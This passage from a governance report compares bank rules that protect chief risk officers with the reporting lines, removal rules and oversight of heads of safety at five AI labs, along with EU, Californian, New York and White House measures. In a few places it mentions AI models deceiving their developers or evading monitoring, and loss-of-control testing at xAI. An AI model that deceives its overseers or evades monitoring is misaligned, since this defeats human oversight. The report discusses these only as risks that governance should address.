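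Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He is an Alphabet executive, and Pichai described his part in the lab's work as advising on models and research, which is less supervisory than the title of chair suggests. He could still be a useful ally for a head of safety, because he no longer has launch dates to meet and Pichai would find it hard to ignore him. But he has no stated duty to review a release, so somebody would have to ask for his help.

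Within weeks, Google also decided to move its AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, as part of a reorganisation in early September. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that some people inside the company feared the move would make the team less independent and less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. The team studies the dangers of AI systems and their effects on society, while global affairs deals with governments and lawmakers, according to TecnoAndroid's *Google sposta 90 dipendenti del team AI responsabile*. Google announced the move in an internal email and did not cut any jobs. King appears from her title to have led the team, but neither account confirms that she moved with it.

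The move is an improvement by one banking test, because the team no longer reports to the executive who builds and ships the models. If the head of global affairs reports to Pichai, two executives of similar rank can take a dispute over a launch to him. Under the old arrangement, the lab's chief could have settled such a dispute alone.

The new superior also has a conflict of interest, though a different one. A global affairs department tries to persuade governments that the company is behaving responsibly. A written finding that a model is dangerous makes that harder, particularly if a regulator later asks to see it. The department may be cautious because it wants to prevent a scandal, or it may want the finding worded more gently.

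Separating a safety team from researchers may do more harm than either motive, as the Basel Committee's 2010 warning about isolated risk managers suggests. A team that joins the lobbyists may hear about a new model later and talk informally less often with the people training it. OpenAI did the opposite in July, when it placed its safety teams inside research.

### What Alphabet's directors oversee

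Alphabet's Audit Committee traditionally oversaw the company's risks. In October 2025 the board created a separate Risk and Compliance Committee, which Alphabet (2026) described in its proxy statement as giving "specialized focus" to regulatory and operational risks. A catastrophe involving Gemini could count as an operational risk, but in this description Alphabet did not name severe risks from AI models or state whether anyone at Google DeepMind reports to the committee.

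Some shareholders wanted a clearer assignment of responsibility and asked Alphabet to write oversight of AI development into the Audit Committee's charter. Their proposal, reproduced in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, would have covered risks to the human rights of users and others, and had the committee discuss significant AI matters with the full board. It received 3.73 percent of the vote in 2026. A proposal to give every share one vote received 31.10 percent at the same meeting, so the founders' voting power does not fully explain the low figure. Some investors may have thought the new risk committee was better suited to oversee AI.

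The AGI Futures Council, whose members include Alphabet directors and Google's senior managers, gives some directors another chance to hear about severe risks from people who understand them. Google says the council's topics are long-term opportunities and risks, including technical safety and security. But the council only makes recommendations, and managers attend it as members, so it is a poor substitute for the private meetings with directors that the Basel Committee wants a CRO to have. A head of safety who thought Kavukcuoglu was rushing a launch might have to say so in front of his colleagues.

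Alphabet's outside auditors report directly to its audit committee, which reviews their performance and independence at least once a year, according to the charter on Alphabet's *Audit Committee* page. Financial regulation requires this kind of protection, so Alphabet already knows how to protect people whose findings may be unwelcome to management. It does not appear to have published anything similar for the people who judge severe AI risk.

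### Safety inside Meta's AI division

Meta develops its most advanced models in Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang. The division released Muse Spark, the first of its Muse models, on 8 April 2026. The same day, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which replaced the company's Frontier AI Framework. Meta called the new version significantly more rigorous.

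The earlier framework committed Meta to keeping the risk of catastrophic outcomes "within tolerable levels". The new one defines threat models, testing procedures and deployment thresholds, and Meta reports that it tested Muse Spark extensively under these rules before releasing it. Thresholds help a head of safety because they give everyone a standard to argue from before a launch date is at stake. Someone still has to decide whether an ambiguous test result has crossed a threshold. The person who decides this at Meta and the name of any executive there whose main job is to assess severe risk are both unconfirmed.

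The safety evaluations appear to take place in or close to Wang's division, since Meta attributes its work with outside evaluators to that division. If the head of safety reports to Wang, Wang can settle a dispute over a Muse release, as Mia Glaese can for releases at OpenAI. Wang presumably reports to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

Zuckerberg also chairs Meta's board and controls most of its shareholder votes, so the second reporting line leads back to him. Meta's board has long had an Audit and Risk Oversight Committee, but it is unconfirmed whether the committee must review decisions under the AI framework. Its members could advise him to delay a model, but if they tried to force him to, he could replace them at the next election of directors. Anthropic's founders have comparable power over some of its directors, but a separate trust elects the majority.

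In July, Meta launched image tools that let people use AI to alter photos others had posted publicly on Instagram, without asking their permission. Fortune (2026) reports that many users were outraged. The harm was far from catastrophic, and Meta's framework for severe risks was not written to prevent it, but the objection was easy to foresee. Either nobody raised it, or somebody did and a more senior person went ahead. The remedy would differ in each case, so it would help to know who approves a release.

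### The delay of Muse

On 15 September 2026, Zuckerberg wrote on X that Meta had delayed Muse by several months to work on safety and security. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) identifies this Muse as the company's personal AI agent, which carries out tasks for its user. It is a different product from Muse Spark, the model Meta released in April. Other news reports called the delayed product simply an AI model.

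Several months is a long delay in this industry, and Meta was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it probably gave up something valuable. The decision is evidence that safety concerns can hold back a product at Meta. It is much weaker evidence about the head of safety's independence, because Zuckerberg did not say who asked for the delay, whether anyone opposed it, or which tests caused concern. He described the delay as part of the company's daily work.

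A routine delay can be a good sign. In a well-run bank, the CRO rarely has to refuse anything formally because the desks know what would be refused and don't ask. But an impatient chief executive can easily drop an informal process. The public learned of this delay because Zuckerberg cited it, in a post arguing against an industry-wide slowdown, to show that labs could restrain themselves. He would have had no reason to write about the testing if Meta had cut it short.

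His case for self-restraint rests largely on incentives. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he argued that people will reject agents that do not act as they intend, and that companies whose models cause harm will face serious legal and financial consequences. He also said that Meta uses most of its computing power to serve users, which he considers safer than using it to improve its own systems, and that outside experts already review some of the division's work.

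The first incentive matters for an agent that might empty its owner's bank account, but it does little to stop a model from helping its user attack someone else, because the user wants that help. The second covers harm to outsiders, and it is stronger at Meta than at a start-up because Meta has far more money to lose in court. But victims would have to prove that the model contributed to the attack, and they could not collect more than the company was able to pay.

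Even if both incentives work perfectly on Zuckerberg, they do not work equally on everyone below him, a difference he does not address in his argument. Like the head of the bond desk, a product manager at Meta can be rewarded for an early launch and have changed jobs by the time the company is sued.

### xAI's unnamed risk owners

xAI makes the Grok models and is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Its current framework took effect on 30 June 2026. In it, xAI (2026) commits to assessing each model for four kinds of risk before releasing it to the public, and to going ahead only if the risks are acceptable. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. The company promises a full assessment at least once a year, and says it may run smaller ones when it updates a model or has a serious incident.

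Under xAI's framework, the final decision on whether a risk is acceptable reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", but xAI does not identify who makes that judgement. In the two-sentence section on governance, xAI states that it has internal governance structures and carries out legal and compliance reviews, but does not mention a head of safety, council or board.

xAI does assign "risk owners", who are responsible for reducing particular risks and watching for critical incidents. It has not published their names, ranks or superiors. The term also promises less than it seems to. In ordinary risk management, the owner of a risk is usually the manager whose work creates it, which makes the head of the bond desk the owner of the desk's losses. A CRO checks the owners. If xAI's risk owners are the engineers who build Grok, it has a first line but has not described a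 second.

xAI states the risk owners' duties in its framework's section on incidents, which also lists warnings from employees, users and automated monitoring as ways to discover a problem. The company may then suspend accounts or temporarily shut down a system. xAI does not specify who orders a shutdown, though a risk owner with that authority would have considerable power. The framework also does not say that risk owners have a vote on whether to release the model.

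Successive versions of xAI's framework have given decision-makers more room for interpretation. In August 2025, xAI (2025) described the framework as setting out quantitative thresholds that it might use to manage risk. The June 2026 version refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" but gives no figures. A $50 million loss limit is useful to a bank's CRO partly because a desk head cannot claim that a $120 million loss is within it. xAI may have kept precise limits internally, but outsiders cannot tell when it has exceeded them.

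The company also changed its example of the danger posed by a model that is good at hacking. In December 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that this ability increases the risk of "a rogue AI". The equivalent sentence in June refers to people using the model in a cyberattack, and elsewhere xAI calls the exact scenarios for losing control "speculative". It still tests for behaviours that might lead to loss of control, such as deception. The view that these scenarios are speculative is scientifically defensible, but it matters who holds it, because a risk owner who found such behaviour would have to persuade that person to take it seriously.

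xAI has also lost people who might have done the persuading. Around the turn of 2026, three people who had worked on its small safety team, including the head of product safety, announced on X that they were leaving. They did not give reasons, and their departures alone do not show that anyone pushed them out.

#### Outside judgements

Page Hedley, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, told WIRED that xAI had the worst safety practices "nearly across the board" among the leading developers. Hedley co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that had helped write a letter raising concerns about xAI as SpaceX prepared to go public. He campaigns for stricter practices, so his view is not neutral.

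In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The institute campaigns on AI risk, but it grades every company on the same six areas, and its reviewers were evidently willing to reward Meta for improving. The grades cover much more than reporting lines, so they do not show that weak independence caused xAI's poor result.

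### xAI within SpaceX

SpaceX filed its prospectus on 21 May 2026. The company told investors that Grok's less restricted "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes create greater legal, regulatory and reputational risk, according to Particle.news' *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok's Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk*. It had also set aside about $530 million for probable losses in court, partly because of complaints that Grok had generated sexualised images of people without their consent, including allegations involving children.

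These disclosures are a small test of Zuckerberg's argument about liability. SpaceX knew that the modes could be expensive and had estimated some of its probable losses, but it offered the modes anyway. Its managers may have judged that the modes would earn more than they cost, which is a normal business decision when the company pays for the harm. In a catastrophe, the same calculation would leave out most of the damage, because the company would not pay for it.

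The prospectus shows that information about Grok's risks reached the people who prepare SpaceX's legal disclosures. It is unconfirmed whether a SpaceX board committee has a stated duty to oversee xAI's models, or whether xAI's safety staff have any right to speak to a director. The June framework came out more than a month after the filing and does not mention SpaceX's board.

Musk founded xAI and is SpaceX's chief executive, so he would probably have the final say on any objection to a Grok release, whichever route it took. He may be receptive, as Infobae lists him among the supporters of Dario Amodei's call in September for slower development. A risk owner who wanted six more weeks could cite that support, but would have no published right to meet him and no published protection from dismissal for asking for the delay.

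## Laws, codes and proposals on risk officers at AI labs

xAI's own framework does not mention a head of safety, but the company has signed part of a European code that describes such a post. Independent experts drafted the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter covers "systemic risk", roughly the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The chapter comes closer to asking for a chief risk officer than the laws of California or New York do.

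### How the EU code divides responsibility

The chapter's text appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Under Measure 8.1, a company that signs the code promises to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the organisation. The measure lists four responsibilities and suggests who should hold each. These responsibilities closely match the three lines model, with the directors above the three lines.

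| Responsibility | Suggested holder | Nearest equivalent at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the risk | Executives who also run research or products | Head of trading |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not run research or products | CRO |
| Assurance | A chief auditor or similar, reporting to the directors or another independent body | Internal audit |
| Oversight | A committee of supervising directors or another independent body | Risk committee |

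The code uses "ownership" in the ordinary sense, which may also be what xAI means by its "risk owners".

The code gives the job of checking the risk owners' work, including the risk assessments, to "at least one member of the management body in its executive function", such as "a Chief Risk Officer or a Vice President, Safety & Security Framework". This person "must not also be responsible" for parts of the business that could create such risk, for example research and product development.

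A lab can sign the code without having such an executive, even though the sentence says "must". The sentence states one of the conditions under which the code presumes that a lab has fulfilled Measure 8.1. A lab that meets all of them, as appropriate for the risks of its models, does not have to defend its arrangements further, but one that falls short can still argue that it has defined responsibilities clearly in a way that suits its structure.

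The conditions also leave out most of what protects a bank's CRO. They do not specify who appoints the monitoring executive, sets that person's pay or may dismiss them. They bar the executive from running research but not from reporting to someone who does, so a lab could arguably comply by placing a vice president for its safety framework under the chief research officer. The OCC's standards for American banks prevent this kind of arrangement by barring the head of a front line unit from overseeing the risk function.

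Two neighbouring measures help a little. Under Measure 8.2, the management body oversees whether risk staff get enough people, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a safety team needs it to test a model, and researchers usually want the same chips to train the next one. Measure 8.3 calls for a "healthy risk culture" and lists possible signs of one, including sufficient independence for risk staff and no dismissal or demotion of anyone who gives the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks. That last example would not cover a head of safety who had warned only the directors.

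#### A joint head of research and safety

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety. Because she runs research and is responsible for the risks it creates, she fits the code's description of a risk owner but not of the monitoring executive. If OpenAI named her for both roles, it would lose the presumption.

OpenAI could name someone else. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, is an obvious candidate if she has no research or product duties, but OpenAI would have to show that she belongs to the management body, which the code defines as the part of the company that sets its strategy and runs it from day to day. The example of a vice president suggests that this body extends beyond the top few executives, but Jain reports to a vice president. She would also be monitoring her own boss's work.

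OpenAI could instead give up the presumption and argue that its Safety Advisory Group and its committee of non-executive directors provide enough independence. That argument is respectable but would be stronger if the framework required the group to report disagreements to the committee. OpenAI's governance framework, published in May, does not name a responsible executive, though the company may have told the Commission more in private.

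Jared Kaplan would raise the same problem if he is still both Anthropic's chief science officer and its Responsible Scaling Officer.

### Who signed, and what changed in August 2026

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the companies that signed the whole code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had not signed by the end of July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

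The European Commission says the code "does not impose obligations". The obligations come from the EU's AI Act, which requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks these rules. *Article 101* of the Act sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of the company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with a hypothetical turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

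Signing the code changes how a lab shows that it complies with the Act. The European Commission (2025) says it will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Other companies must show compliance in other ways, and the Commission expects them to explain how their measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code's measures. They may also receive more requests for information. Measure 8.1 therefore affects Meta, which has not signed, indirectly, because Meta may have to explain who does the work that the code assigns to a monitoring executive. A signatory can withdraw at any time, but it would then face the same questions.

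The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The subjects Mondaq lists do not include the division of responsibilities. The Commission did not name the recipients, though one of its vice presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

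A lab's safety framework must describe how it allocates responsibility for systemic risk, so the AI Office can check the allocation without a special investigation. The Office could ask OpenAI which executive monitors the work that Glaese oversees. As of early December 2026, no such question and no fine over Measure 8.1 appears to have become public.

### What American measures say about the risk post

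A law that protected heads of safety the way banking rules protect CROs would cover who holds the post, whom that person reports to, and how the lab may remove them. The main American measures mostly leave these matters to the labs.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who holds the post | Reporting line | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Left to the lab | Left to the lab | No retaliation for certain warnings |
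| New York's RAISE Act, original text | Replaced in March 2026 | Senior personnel whom the lab designates | None known | None known |
| New York's RAISE Act, amended text | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | None known | None known | None known |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed 29 September 2026 | An internal team, with no named head | Teams report to a board committee | Nothing |

#### California's SB 53

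SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which must cover their "internal governance controls", according to a summary by the law firm ZwillGen. A lab could comply by describing either a powerful chief risk officer or an informal committee of researchers.

The law holds labs to what they publish. If Anthropic wrote into its framework that its directors must approve the removal of the RSO, California's attorney general could act against the company for breaking that promise. A lab can therefore bind itself if it wants to, but cautious lawyers also have a reason to promise less. This may be why the documents labs write for legal purposes tend to be vaguer than their older policies.

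Breaking such a promise might also go unnoticed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but even Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the bill, said it "does a little, not enough".

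Its whistleblower provisions matter more to a head of safety. The California Legislature (2025) describes them as "enhanced" protections for employees who report AI safety violations. They cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which fits a head of safety and their staff almost exactly. A developer may not retaliate against these employees for warning the authorities or a superior about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for these warnings and share them with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that they don't have to share a warning with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

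A head of safety who loses the job a week after telling the chief executive that a model will help people build biological weapons has a good legal case. But in the disputed launch described at the start of this report, the tests were unclear and the head of safety only wanted six more weeks. An objection based on uncertainty is hard to present as a warning of a specific and substantial danger, and such objections are probably more common.

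Even a successful claim comes after the dismissal. A bank that needs its directors' approval to dismiss its CRO has to make its case beforehand, while the directors can still refuse.

#### SB 813 and Illinois's SB 315

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, introduced in California in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify developers' precautions, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. These organisations could have made an independent risk officer a condition of certification, but the bill as introduced did not require them to. SB 813 does not appear to have become law. It is unconfirmed whether Illinois's SB 315 contains anything on risk officers.

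#### New York's RAISE Act

New York law briefly had a clause that dealt directly with the post. The RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 required large developers to publish a safety protocol that included the "designation of senior personnel responsible for oversight", according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary.

Hochul had signed the Act on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments replaced the protocol with a "frontier AI framework", the term California uses. The protocol had included the requirement to designate somebody.

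The loss was modest, since a lab could have designated its head of research. But rules on reporting and removal first require a named person, and the public would have known whom to ask about after a reorganisation like OpenAI's.

New York may still be the state most likely to return to the subject of risk officers at AI labs. The amended Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to administer it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The department also supervises banks, and its cybersecurity rules already require financial firms to appoint a chief information security officer who reports to the board at least once a year. A similar rule for AI labs would be familiar to its staff, though they might need the legislature's permission to write one.

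### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord is a single page and voluntary. Under its four layers of control, the companies agree to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it again, and "designate an independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee the arrangement.

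Under the accord's best provision for a head of safety, this committee is to receive reports from the teams that operate the controls and from internal and external auditors, and to ensure that the company fixes any problems (text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). If a lab lets those teams report directly to the committee, their head gains something like a CRO's second reporting line. But the chief executive's office may soften the reports if they go through it first.

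The accord does not specify which of these a lab should do. It also doesn't define "independent", name a head for the internal team or bar that person from also running research. The committee has no stated power to delay a release. The accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can pick an auditor and agree with it on what to examine.

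OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees on safety when they signed, so this promise may have required little change from them. It requires more of Meta and xAI, neither of which is publicly known to have a board committee with that duty. Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step". He could support that claim by naming the committee's members, but it is unconfirmed whether Meta has done so.

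The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. A federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or around the start of February 2027. As far as is known, its instructions do not cover risk officers.

### What experts supported in 2023 and 2024

Before any of these measures existed, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed experts on what labs should do (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). They invited 92 people from AI labs, universities and civil society, and 51 responded, rating how far they agreed with each of 50 statements.

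Ninety-eight percent of the 51 respondents, or all but about one, somewhat or strongly agreed that labs should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, try to make their models misbehave, have outsiders audit them, and restrict how people use them. The 50 proposals also included a chief risk officer and a board risk committee, but neither is among the near-unanimous examples in the paper's abstract.

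The survey is better evidence that these ideas were taken seriously than that they work. The researchers chose whom to invite, and people who favour stricter governance may have been more likely to respond. It is also easy to agree that a lab should have a chief risk officer when the survey does not ask whether that officer can overrule the chief executive.

A larger survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), asked 76 experts about 27 measures. They rated reporting safety incidents and sharing security information as the most effective, with 70 to 91 percent agreement depending on the type of risk. Agreement on outside audits before release ranged from 62 to 87 percent. At least 91 percent thought each measure was technically feasible.

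The most popular measures in both surveys mostly concern identifying dangers and reporting them. The question of who inside the lab can act on that information got less attention, and legislators have had much the same priorities.

### Schuett's case for three lines and an internal auditor

Jonas Schuett, the survey's lead author, has made the most detailed argument for copying banks' structure. "Three lines of defense against risks from AI" (2023) suggests how labs could adopt the three lines model. Schuett expected the model to close gaps where each team assumed another was handling a risk, make risk management more effective, and give directors a better view of what managers were doing.

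The first benefit matters most where risks combine, for example when a model is good at both hacking and evading monitoring, and different teams test for each ability.

Many banks had three lines of defence before 2008 and still failed, and a British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the model had given banks a false sense of security. Schuett's proposal would help a lab that doesn't know who is responsible for a risk more than one where everybody knows but the responsible person is afraid to speak.

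His second proposal deals with that more directly. In "Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function", he argued that labs should have auditors who are independent of senior management and report to the board. The auditors would look for weak risk management, tell the directors how much risk the company was actually taking, and receive complaints from whistleblowers.

An auditor reviewing the disputed launch some months later might find that the head of product had seen the test results before the head of safety did, or that a written objection had never reached the directors. The auditor would not decide whether the lab needed six more weeks. Managers who expect such an audit have a reason to keep better records and conceal less.

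Schuett acknowledged that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practices. The last problem is especially serious at AI labs, where methods for testing whether a model is deceiving its developers may be only months old. A bank's auditor can compare the bank's loss calculations with decades of established practice.

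The EU code is the most important successor to these proposals because it ties a similar structure to a law with fines. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) then turned the code into a sample document for an imaginary lab, with a section on defining responsibilities, allocating resources and promoting a healthy risk culture. The White House accord has similar layers. None of these successors requires the directors' approval to remove the risk officer.

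### Embedded evaluators and bank examiners

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outsiders work inside their companies. Dario Amodei made the commitment for Anthropic on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, giving outsiders access like that of employees. OpenAI named four organisations, including METR, for a first round of assessments in November.

These embedded evaluators resemble the examiners whom American regulators station year-round at the largest banks. Both can attend meetings and see work in progress, so they may learn of a dispute while it is still going on. An outsider's presence helps a head of safety who asks for six more weeks, because the chief executive cannot later claim that nobody objected.

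The resemblance ends when the company refuses to cooperate. A bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away. The law entitles them to its records, and deliberately obstructing an examination is a crime. Their agency can order the bank to change its practices, fine it and, in serious cases, ban an executive from banking. In 2026, regulators made these powers harder to use over poor governance, but they still have them.

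An embedded evaluator has only the access the lab agreed to give, whereas a bank examiner does not depend on the bank's agreement. If the lab withholds a test result, the evaluator can complain, publish what the agreement allows or leave. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic has not yet given its evaluators all the access it promised. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back also has some reason to soften criticism.

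Evaluators can often speak publicly, which gives them one advantage over bank examiners. Examiners' findings are confidential, and most customers of Silicon Valley Bank knew nothing of its supervisors' concerns until it was failing. METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack within weeks, while OpenAI was still deciding how to respond. A company preparing to sell shares may be more alarmed by a critical public report than by a confidential letter.

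External evaluation only works if employees can talk to the evaluators freely. After OpenAI's disputed dismissal of Tomek Korbak, its main technical contact for METR, other employees may hesitate to answer evaluators' questions. Neither company has published a rule that would protect a head of safety who answered such questions candidly.

The AI Office's legal powers are closer to a bank supervisor's. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses access. But it does not station staff at the labs. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute page, the chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter supported expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people and expected the chapter to cover 5 to 15 companies. That would be about 7 to 20 people per company, enough to ask regularly who is in charge of risk and why the previous person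 left.

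## The bank rules and the labs compared clause by clause

The Basel Committee, the OCC and the European Union all want directors to vote on removing a bank's CRO. None of the five labs has published a similar rule for its head of safety. The table compares the labs with the bank rules on this and eight other clauses, as they stood in early December 2026.

The marks compare each lab with the Basel text, which covers all nine clauses. "Not published" means that outsiders cannot tell whether the company has a rule, and it may have a firm internal one. Each date is that of the latest document, event or news report used for the mark.

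| Clause | Basel | US rules | EU and UK | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | To the board or its risk committee | Fed: to the risk committee and the chief executive | EU: can report to supervising directors independently of management | Not met, Aug 2026 | Not published, Jul 2026 | Not published, Sep 2026 | Not published, Apr 2026 | Not published, Jun 2026 |
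| Direct access | Unrestricted, with private meetings | OCC: unrestricted | EU: direct | Not published, Aug 2026 | Partly met, Jul 2026 | Not published, Feb 2026 | Not published, Apr 2026 | Not published, Jun 2026 |
| Board committee | Separate risk committee, mostly independent | Fed: separate risk committee, independent chair | UK: a named director, usually the risk committee's chair, protects the risk function's independence | Met, Oct 2025 | Met, Oct 2026 | Partly met, Oct 2025 | Partly met, Sep 2026 | Not published, Sep 2026 |
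| Approval of appointment and removal | Board or risk committee, for both | OCC: the same; Fed: no vote | EU and UK: directors approve removal beforehand; UK: regulators approve appointment | Not published, Aug 2026 | Not published, Jul 2026 | Not published, Apr 2026 | Not published, Apr 2026 | Not published, Jun 2026 |
| Disclosure of removal | Public | Only if the CRO is a top-paid executive of a listed company | EU: no announcement required | Not met, Aug 2026 | Partly met, Oct 2024 | Not published, Sep 2026 | Not published, Apr 2026 | Not published, Jun 2026 |
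| Pay | Board or risk committee approves | OCC: the same; Fed: pay must allow objective assessment | EU: remuneration committee or supervising directors oversee it | Not published, Dec 2025 | Not published, Jul 2026 | Not published, Apr 2026 | Not published, Apr 2026 | Not published, Jun 2026 |
| Dual-hatting | None in principle | OCC: nobody who runs a front line unit may oversee risk | EU: separate post, except at smaller banks | Partly met, Aug 2026 | Not met, Oct 2024 | Partly met, Mar 2026 | Not published, Apr 2026 | Not published, Jun 2026 |
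| Power to stop a decision | Influence and challenge; veto optional | OCC: must tell directors of serious disagreements | EU: veto over loans optional | Partly met, Sep 2026 | Met, Jul 2026 | Partly met, Apr 2026 | Not published, Apr 2026 | Not published, Jun 2026 |
| Notice to a supervisor | Discuss the reasons for a removal | None required | EU: significant banks should give the main reasons promptly; UK: must notify and explain | Not published, Aug 2026 | Not published, Jul 2026 | Not published, Apr 2026 | Not published, Apr 2026 | Not published, Jun 2026 |

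Of the 45 marks for the labs, 31 are "not published". All three "not met" marks are for OpenAI or Anthropic, partly because outsiders know more about them. Meta and xAI might do better or worse if they disclosed as much.

Several marks are close calls. OpenAI's Saachi Jain has no known research post, but her superior runs research, so OpenAI partly meets the clause on dual-hatting. Anthropic's mark on the same clause depends on Jared Kaplan still being both its chief science officer and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). At Google DeepMind, Helen King's main job is responsibility, but she leads the council with the chief operating officer. Meta's board has an audit and risk committee, but the committee's duties under the AI framework are unconfirmed.

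The labs do best on board committees and worst on the clauses that protect the head of safety's job and pay. After 2008, supervisors likewise found that more banks had reformed their boards than their risk functions. Part of the reason is probably that a company can create a committee without giving up any power over its staff.

### A launch dispute from Monday to Friday

Suppose a company plans to launch a product in ten days. On Monday, its head of risk writes to the chief executive that the tests are inconclusive and asks for six more weeks. On Friday, the chief executive moves her to a new post studying long-term risks, at the same pay. A rule that covers only dismissals would not help her, because she still works for the company.

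#### At a bank

Under the Basel principles, the directors should approve the move because it is a change to the CRO position. Clause 10.107 of the Basel Committee's *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026) also applies when a CRO is "removed from their position", which covers a transfer as well as a dismissal. The bank should therefore announce the change and discuss its reasons with the supervisor, but the clause sets no deadline for either.

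At a large American national bank, the OCC's standards call for the board or its risk committee to vote on the transfer. The directors should have heard about the dispute before Friday, because it was a significant disagreement between the CRO and the chief executive. The bank does not have to tell the OCC about the transfer. If the CRO was a named executive officer of a listed company, the company would probably have to file a Form 8-K within four business days, by the following Thursday.

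The Federal Reserve's rules for the parent company do not require a vote to remove the CRO. They require her to report to the risk committee at least quarterly, but she may be replaced before the next report.

In the European Union, a chief executive cannot remove a bank's chief risk officer (CRO) until the supervising directors have approved it. A significant bank should then promptly give its banking supervisor the main reasons. A British bank needs the same approval from its directors and must tell its regulators why the CRO left the post. The regulators must also approve a permanent successor, though a stand-in can serve for up to 12 weeks without their approval.

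#### At a lab

If OpenAI's executives moved the head of preparedness out of her post after she objected to a release, no published rule would require them to get anyone else's approval or require the company to tell anyone. The Safety Advisory Group could still recommend a delay, and Sam Altman could still reject its advice. The directors could halt the release, but no published rule requires anyone to tell them about her objection. The public might hear of the move only from her, as happened when Joaquin Quiñonero Candela left the preparedness post in 2025.

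The RSO at Anthropic could probably block the launch on Monday by withholding approval. But that power belongs to whoever holds the post, so if Dario Amodei appointed a new RSO on Friday, the new one could approve the launch on Saturday. If the decision was part of a Risk Report, the directors and trustees would promptly receive it along with staff comments on the draft. They might see the original objection, but they wouldn't necessarily learn that the person who made it had been replaced.

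The weakest point in Anthropic's otherwise strong arrangements is that the RSO has a veto but can be removed without a vote. A bank's CRO who is protected from such removal may resist pressure longer, even without a veto.

Outside investors could do little to protect the RSO's job. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that investors can enforce the company's trust agreement only if they have held at least 10 percent of certain votes for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. The 10 percent calculation leaves out the founders' special share, but a stake that large could still cost on the order of $100 billion at the company's expected value. Even if an investor could afford it, none of the published trust powers protects the RSO's job.

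At Google DeepMind, the unnamed governance function would still have to accept the risk before release. No published rule specifies whether the head of risk sits on it, or whether she would lose that seat if she lost her post. At Meta and xAI, outsiders do not know who would decide on the launch or the transfer.

California's SB 53 might help her afterwards, but a letter that calls the tests inconclusive may not qualify for its protection.

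### Building safeguards and judging them

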